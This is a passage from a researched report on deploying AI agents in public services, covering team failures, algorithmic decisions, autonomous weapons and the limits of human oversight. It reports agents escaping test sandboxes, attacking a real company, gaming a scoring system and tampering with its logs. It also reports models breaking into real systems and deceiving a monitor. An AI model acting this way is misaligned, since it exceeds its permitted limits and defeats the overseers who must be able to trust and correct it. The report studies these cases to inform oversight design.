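Agents that work in groups can spread a bad idea. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep each one in its own sealed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

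The investigation covered July 7 to 13, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the company responded with more isolated test environments and stricter alignment requirements. Isolation was also the original safeguard, but the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

Ordinary office teams are more likely to have the opposite problem, in which each agent does its own part and none looks at the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same work to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight programmers who could not contact one another.

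The agents' main task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have had to treat 27 of them to meet the first goal, at an average cost of $1,445 across all patients. Because the goals conflicted, the researchers could see which one the agents sacrificed. In a second task, recommending news articles, the goal of popularity conflicted with the goal of avoiding misinformation. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

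| Version of Claude | Sepsis cases caught: team compared with one agent | Recommendations free of misinformation: team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower | 12–17 points lower |

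For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis gap was 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28, but it had the smallest gap on the news task. A deployer therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how the team will behave.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, found that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than a single agent. Across the five models, a single agent caught on average 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted statistically for 84% of it.

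This strongly supports the explanation but does not prove it. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager, before dividing the work, set out what the whole system had to achieve. On the sepsis task, teams with both caught 32 points more of the cases than ordinary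 teams and did slightly better on average than a single agent. On the news task, most models' teams with both scored close to a single agent, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

In another experiment, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1's teams above a single agent's, although several other models had shown little difference between teams and single agents to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic, which also supported the research, and the conflicts between goals were artificial, since a real hospital, for example, could decide to spend more.

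These results complicate the lesson of Replit and Kiro. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions, which makes them less likely to delete someone's database. In a team, the same restraint can lead an agent to ignore a danger outside its assigned part. Suppose a council used one agent to check the Thoms' benefits, another to calculate their award and a third to handle their letters. Each could do its job properly while the eviction notice went unanswered. Telling every agent to take more initiative would bring back the risk of overreach, whereas appointing one as safety lead gives only that agent permission to act on what it finds.

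### What the incidents cannot show

Nobody knows how many agents ran over the same months without trouble, so the incidents do not give a failure rate. Anthropic's review of its hacking exercises comes closest to providing one. In July, the company searched 141,006 runs and found six that broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, confirmed the four known incidents and found no others as serious.

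Most of the runs behind those figures never put Claude in the situation that caused the failures, so the figures understate how often it fails in that situation. When Anthropic recreated it with an exercise that Claude could solve only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An agent can therefore have an excellent overall record and still fail often in an unusual situation.

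Many of the incidents also come from tests. In the hacking exercises, Claude was told to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But Replit's customer and Matplotlib's volunteer were not part of a safety test, and some of the October cases arose while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for work. Anthropic also appears often here partly because it searched its records and published what it found, and a company that never looked would seem safer.

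People make the same kinds of mistake. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted data from its live database while trying to fix a fault, and customers lost about six hours of work. Psychologists described diffusion of responsibility in the 1960s, based on experiments on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents may differ in how readily their mistakes repeat. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company, whereas four engineers might not all have made that error. To learn whether its agent was more dangerous than its clerks, a council would have to give both the same claims, including some awkward ones, and count each group's serious mistakes.

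## Should some decisions stay with people?

Psychologists have compared people's predictions with those of simple formulas since at least the 1940s, and the people have seldom been more accurate. Anyone who wants to reserve a decision for a person therefore needs a better reason than the belief that people decide more accurately.

### How machines compare with professionals

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which professionals and statistical rules made the same predictions about people's health or behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the professionals did substantially better in 6–16%. Many of the rules were crude, but they had the advantage of giving the same fact the same weight every time.

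The best-known legal test concerns bail. New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City. Nobody could know what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to choose the riskiest for simulated jailing until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results. From this and further simulations, they estimated that using the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail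 about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. The judges did worse partly because they treated irrelevant details as informative.

Each of those rules predicts one thing, but a language model can read a whole file, and recent trials have tested models on real ones. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors each suggested diagnoses, and two other doctors scored the suggestions without knowing whose they were. When patients first arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors. By the time patients were admitted to a ward, it led the better doctor by less than three percentage points.

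Much stronger models than o1 now exist, but the test covered only part of the job. The doctors worked from text alone, and the researchers point out that emergency staff mostly decide which patients to treat first and where to send them. The scorers gave the same rating only 54% of the time, so judging which answers were right was partly a matter of opinion.

Newer models have also done well at planning treatment. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of 150 primary-care cases, reviewers rated 20.7% of doctors' plans as poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% of those from Claude Opus. But a good written plan does not show that a model can safely act alone, and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are not yet ready to do so.

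*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 70,000 real job applicants to an interview with either a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and they offered jobs to 12% more of the applicants interviewed by the AI than of those interviewed by a recruiter. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adds that 18% more started work and stayed at least a month. The trial covered only one recruitment provider and one type of job, and some applicants refused to talk to a machine, but it is still good evidence for letting an agent conduct interviews while a person makes the hiring decision.

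The results in law are more mixed. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had also decided. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply, AI models made no mistakes and human judges made some. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that examiners for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber found wrong judicial panels and citations of nonexistent provisions in rulings that models had written for the chamber's entrance exam. Newer models may well have overcome these faults.

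### What an average leaves out

Suppose a council gets 10% of its decisions wrong, and so does the tribunal that hears appeals against them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If both rely on the same model, both could be wrong in the same 10% of cases, and appeals would correct none of the errors, even though each body's average accuracy is unchanged.

Buying a different model may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

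The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If employers had picked applicants at random, 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the gap overstates the effect of shared errors.

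*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scored people on how they played online games. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American companies, rejections followed the pattern that independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics data end in 2022, before employers had language-model agents, but the same mechanism would apply to them.

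Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics exaggerate the danger of decision-makers sharing an algorithm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, because a runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. This reply works well for jobs but much less well for benefits or bail, where there is no fixed number of places and each person has to clear a threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms gives each person a better chance of being accepted somewhere when the threshold is fixed, and that a single algorithm wastes information that several could have pooled. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is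 the more accurate choice for each user.

Agreement alone proves little, since twenty councils would all be right to refuse an ineligible applicant. Jo (2026) explains in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher treats as independent and on which models and cases they include. A regulator would need to look for cases where several councils wrongly refused the same applicant.

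An average can also measure the wrong thing. The bail algorithm predicted missed court dates. A judge might release a risky defendant so that her children don't go into care, but if she then missed court, the data would record only that. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that a prediction has to be part of a fuller account of what the decision-maker values. In the housing office, if a council scored its agent on money saved, the agent would improve its score by moving the Smiths to the cheaper home before their daughter's exams.

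### Reasons to keep a person

Quebec's courts have adopted guidelines that leave judging to judges, partly because generative AI "is not subject to any form of accountability" (Global News, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*). The idea behind them is that a person who loses a home or goes to prison deserves reasons from somebody who acted on those reasons and can answer for them. Eric Posner, the law professor behind the war-crimes experiment, doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its decision (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

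Posner says there is also a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them. Researchers can test a machine by changing one fact and running the case again to see whether the result changes, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the first hearing. This weakens the case for preferring human explanations, but people are still needed for accountability, because nobody can discipline a model or vote it out of office. An official can take responsibility for a machine's decision after considering the case properly. The need for accountability therefore supports a right of appeal to a person who can change the result, but it doesn't require a ban on machines making the first decision.

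Discretion is harder to assess. After the council refused Sarah's claim, it looked for other ways to help her because somebody saw that the rule had not dealt with her problem. Posner worries that models apply law the way students do, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but failed.

But discretion also lets in prejudice and mood. Mullainathan, one of the bail researchers, notes that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. A judge who shows more sympathy to an appealing defendant shows less to an unappealing one who did the same thing. Unlike a formula, a language model can take account of a wheelchair or an exam if its instructions allow. GPT-4o was rigid, but it is only one model, and now an old one. For most administrative work, then, unforeseen cases are a reason for better AI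 and an easy way to reach a person when a case is unusual.

The argument for leaving decisions to people is stronger in the higher courts, where judges develop the law by deciding cases that nobody foresaw. In *What a difference a year makes*, a 2025 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, pointed to the risk that machine judgments would reflect the state of the model that made them. If later models learned from those judgments, the law could stop developing.

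A criminal sentence includes a forecast of whether the offender will reoffend, but it also expresses a community's condemnation of what the offender did. A model could make the forecast perfectly and still have no standing to express that condemnation.

A judge's authority comes from law, and a legislature could give the same authority to a machine. People already accept automatic penalties. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos recalls predictions that the public would never tolerate speed cameras. He has come to accept that some people might prefer a machine to decide even the custody of a child, because it would remove emotion from the decision. But the legal news site Legal Cheek reports that he calls the right to a human judge "deeply entrenched" and thinks only legislation should remove it. That seems right. If a decision needs the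 community's authority, an understaffed court or ministry cannot hand it to software on its own initiative. The need for that authority supports a ban that elected representatives could lift, though they would have least reason to do so for sentencing, because the offender has not consented to the process.

Finally, a person can refuse. A government that wants to deport its opponents or fire on a crowd needs clerks and soldiers to cooperate, and any of them may decline. People usually obey, and developers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But whoever controls the model can remove that training from every copy at once, whereas a government has to persuade or replace its soldiers one by one. Better AI cannot solve this problem, because the people a refusal is meant to restrain may decide what the AI refuses. Nor can an appeal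 help people who have already been killed. This is the best argument for an absolute ban, though it covers few decisions and gives a council little reason to keep clerks on the Thoms' claim.

### Judging

Most courts that have written rules on AI leave decisions to judges. On October 9, 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales promised to use AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning or discretion. The judge must check and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable.

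Quebec is stricter. Its judges may use AI to translate or rephrase what they have already written, but not to assess evidence or credibility or to draft their reasons. The courts there felt some urgency after a newspaper reported in March that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist.

American practice varies more. In February, a federal appeals court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). In August, Illinois judge Sarah Smith issued an order saying she uses AI for research and drafting but never delegates decisions to it (National Law Review, *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*). A broader effort to write court rules for AI has stalled, partly over how to define AI (Law360, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As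 Attys, Judges Protest*).

All these rules depend on a distinction between helping a judge and deciding for one. Vos doubts that it will last, because he says a judge who receives 1,000 machine-made decisions will approve them under pressure of time and money. Whether human reviewers catch errors is therefore crucial to rules like England's. Sinha (2026) reports in *UK judge says AI will decide cases* that Vos thinks it inevitable that AI will decide cases in some fields, and that in a speech in Sydney he urged lawyers to resist this unless the parties give fully informed consent. Consent means less, though, if the alternative is waiting years for a judge. Private arbitration, where both sides agree on who will decide, has already begun moving towards AI decisions, and the American Arbitration Association has an AI-driven platform.

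Courts also have to decide what counts as reasonable, a word the law often uses to bring in ordinary people's standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 such questions to people and to AI models, and the models' answers varied far less than people's. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. If one model decided every such case, its view would replace the range of views people hold.

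The range in judges' decisions is itself a kind of unfairness to the person who gets the harsher judge. For a small debt, where the law is settled and the loser can appeal to a person, consistency matters more, and a machine could reasonably make the first decision if both sides agreed. The case for a human judge is much stronger when people disagree about the standard itself or the state wants to punish someone.

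### Lethal force

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Some use AI, and others follow simpler programming. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says such weapons are already in use. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

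There is a serious case for delegation even here. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and it might identify a target better than an exhausted soldier can. Some missile defences have to react faster than a person could. But good average results in testing offer little reassurance when an enemy keeps changing tactics, and one flaw in shared software could send a thousand drones after the same kind of wrong target. Nobody can appeal the decision, and the drones would carry out an unlawful order unless their owner chose to prevent it.

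Those considerations support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but one that would still allow missile defences under human control. The ICRC wants much the same, and also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes a similar proposal, which would also prohibit any system that operates without meaningful human control.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks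 on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners told the Associated Press that governments had put off the problem for two more years (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a vote. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for negotiations. But a treaty made that way would not bind the military powers that stayed out of it, and those powers are building many of the weapons.

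Some opponents of a treaty think existing law may be enough. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, an American advocacy group, made this argument in Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. They also require commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack. A commander who doesn't know what the weapon will strike, or when, has little basis for that judgement.

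## Can human oversight of an agent work?

English judges must check every AI output they use, Medicare requires a clinician to make every refusal, and Utah's doctors began by checking every renewal. All three rely on human oversight, which means a person can understand, check, stop or reverse what an AI system does. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. An agent is even harder to oversee because it may act many times before anyone sees a result.

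### Approving, watching and auditing

A council officer can oversee an agent by approving each action in advance, by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by auditing a record of what it did. Engineers often call the approver a human "in the loop" and the watcher a human "on the loop". The three jobs place different demands on the officer.

| What the overseer needs | Approving each action | Watching and intervening | Auditing afterwards |
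|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed action and the evidence for it | A live view of the agent's work, with alerts | A full record of what the agent read and did |
| Competence | Enough knowledge to decide the case alone | Enough practice to take over midway | Skill in spotting patterns across cases |
| Time | Long enough to read the evidence | Long enough to react before harm occurs | Long enough to study each case, and soon enough to prevent repeats |
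| Authority | To refuse without being punished for it | To halt the whole system | To reopen cases and change the system |
| A way to undo the action | Seldom needed, as nothing has happened yet | Needed for steps the agent has already taken | Essential, as every action has taken effect |

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If an officer halts the agent after it has promised the Thoms' landlord his rent but before it has paid him, the family could end up worse off than if the agent had finished. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) borrows a principle from safety engineering that would help here: designers should give a system a safe state to fall back on when it fails.

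Auditing takes less work, but it comes too late for anyone the mistake has already hurt. It may still be the only way to find repeated errors. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old transcripts, months after the earliest one. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer works to manage risk once AI acts autonomously, but that is too pessimistic about repeated errors.

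Crootof and colleagues also list nine reasons for putting a person in such a system. Several have little to do with accuracy, such as treating an applicant with dignity, slowing the process down or preserving a job. A caseworker who listens properly to Mrs Thom has done something worthwhile even if she never corrects the software. But Medicare and Utah present their reviewers as a protection against mistakes, so it is fair to judge the reviewers by how many mistakes they catch.

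### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

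A product that was wrong so often would probably not stay in a hospital for long. The experiment also compared good advice with bad, so some of the gap must come from good advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that addresses this second problem by including a baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. A reviewer with a good machine may therefore make better decisions on average but worse ones in the cases the review is meant to catch.

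The effort needed to correct an AI also affects oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Many approval screens also make refusing more work than accepting, because accepting takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation.

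Doctors can also fail to benefit from a machine that is right. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Adding a person to a machine does not reliably combine the strengths of both, and Crootof and colleagues warn that it can easily produce "the worst of both worlds", where the person slows the software down but it still runs too fast for the person to think.

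Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They take this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. However, the results would look much the same if doctors had largely ignored the chatbot, and they do not show what doctors did when it was wrong.

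The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an external audit of VioGén in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and the audit found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers caught the system's errors, because if VioGén were right in 95% of cases, ideal reviewers would agree with it exactly that often. An agreement rate is informative only alongside evidence of how often the system is wrong and whether reviewers disagree with it in those cases.

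### A thousand approvals a day

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims in which the treatment was not among those Cigna listed for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors could sign off the refusals in batches.

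Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review happened after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, however. Some of the refusals may well have been correct, but if the reported speed is right, the doctors cannot have read most of the files, and their signatures added almost no scrutiny to the software's decisions.

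A reviewer with much more time can still miss many errors. Suppose an officer has to approve 1,000 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day, with about 29 seconds for each and no breaks, and 1% of the actions, or ten a day, are wrong. If the officer catches 60% of the errors, four get through. If tiredness and trust in the agent reduce the catch rate to 20%, eight get through. These rates are illustrative rather than measured, but the task is realistic. The officer comes across an error about once every 48 minutes, after approving roughly 99 correct actions.

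Checking each action for five minutes would take more than ten officers. One officer at that pace could check 96 actions a day, and a random 96 would contain only about one of the ten errors. Slower checking by the same officer therefore helps only if the council can tell which actions are risky. *How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) suggests rationing attention by having human experts review algorithmic decisions only on appeal. That would save a lot of time, but it wouldn't help people who don't know they have grounds to appeal.

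Reviewers can also block correct actions. If the officer wrongly blocks 1% of the 990 correct actions, that is about ten a day, more than the six errors caught at the 60% rate. Blocking a payment may only delay it, but a late rent payment can be serious for a family already in arrears.

Green's other main objection is that oversight gives public bodies a false sense of security, so they adopt faulty algorithms they should have rejected. For example, a council that trusts its officers to catch mistakes might buy a cheaper agent that is wrong 2% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, if officers caught 20% of the errors, 16 would get through each day, compared with ten if the council had bought the better agent and checked nothing. An officer who catches two errors in ten still helps two people, which is a reason to keep the officer but not to accept a worse agent.

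Reviewers can lack guidance and support from managers as well as time. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, staff sent debt notices without proper review because managers had set volume targets.

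Reviewers may also put their employer first without being ordered to. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and others saw none. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Human review can therefore pass on the bias it was meant to remove, even when it looks conscientious.

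### Why agents are harder to oversee

Most of this evidence concerns a person who receives one answer and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes a series of actions. The agent could wait for an officer to approve each action in a long task, but the council would then lose most of the time it had hoped to save. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it calls such approval "impossible by construction".

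Long tasks also use up approvals quickly. If the agent takes 40 steps to deal with a housing claim, the officer's 1,000 approvals cover only 25 households. Worse, the officer sees each case one step at a time. If the agent asks permission to file Mrs Thom's email as proof of rent, the officer can rightly approve. But the agent never proposes to act on the eviction notice she mentions in the email, and the officer can't correct that omission by refusing a step.

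An auditor with the whole file is more likely to notice the eviction, provided the file includes the original email. If it contains only the agent's summary, the auditor depends on the judgement of the agent being audited. Anthropic's monitor had a similar problem when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real.

A person who watches an agent live has to keep up with it. OpenAI's agents found a universal cheat for their test within four hours, less than one shift. By the time a watcher understands what is happening, the agent may have sent a letter, deleted a database or paid the wrong person. A second letter from the council would not undo what the landlord learned from the first.

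Monitoring software can help people keep up with AI agents. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that monitoring agents is getting harder.

Overseers may also be getting worse at their job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator also gets less practice at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to agents and states, "Oversight degrades the overseer." A new housing officer who has only approved an agent's awards may never learn to set one. Experienced officers can supervise the first agents well because they used to do the work themselves, so a successful trial with them may be little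 evidence that their successors can do the same.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly because agents are meant to work largely without supervision.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person's presence protects the system and the organisation behind it from responsibility.

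Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and another vessel, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

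Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about the system, so pilots' training materials did not explain it adequately. The pilots had formal control of the aircraft but lacked the information they needed to exercise that control.

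An officer with 29 seconds per action is in a similar position. If the Thoms lose their home, the log will show that a named person approved every step. The council can say that a member of staff made the decision, and the provider can say that its agent only recommended it. The doctors whose names go on Utah's AI prescriptions face the same risk.

This does not excuse every reviewer. An officer who had the file, enough time and the power to refuse, but approved the award without reading the file, has failed at the job. After a failure, it is useful to find out whether a competent person in the same position could have caught the error, because if the organisation only disciplines the officer, the next one will have the same 29 seconds. The EDPS recommends examining the design of the oversight itself, including how many alerts the person had to handle and whether the procedures told them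 when to act.

### When review helps

Utah's doctors questioned 9% of the renewals that Doctronic's agent recommended, so they were evidently not approving everything. They were qualified to make the decision themselves and saw each case before the pharmacy did. The number of errors they missed is unknown, but this process is much closer to real review than the one ProPublica described at Cigna.

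One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers decide first. In some radiology departments, doctors record their own reading of a scan before they see the AI's, and the EDPS says this can make them think harder about the case. An officer could do the same with the Thoms' award by writing down a figure before seeing the agent's. Doing this for every database query would be impractical, so the method works best for a few important decisions.

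Training can help if it shows people how the system fails. The radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they are also trained in AI.

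Explanations are less dependable. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations significantly reduced accuracy when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. The EDPS describes other research suggesting that explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and the reviewer has something to gain from getting the answer right. Explanations probably help when they make the answer easier to check, for example by linking to the sentence in Mrs Thom's email about the eviction rather than confidently arguing that the file is complete.

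A second reviewer, like an appeal tribunal, adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If two officers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%, and fewer than two of the ten daily errors would get through. They would catch fewer if they both read the same misleading summary. For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for more than one person to review the case independently. It also calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

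American railway rules take these limits into account. According to Crootof and colleagues, designers must give train operators adequate warning before they need to act, keep them from relying too heavily on the machine, and tell them what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what people did. Crootof and colleagues consider this successful regulation, but no controlled trial supports that judgement, and a train's controls change far less often than an agent's tools.

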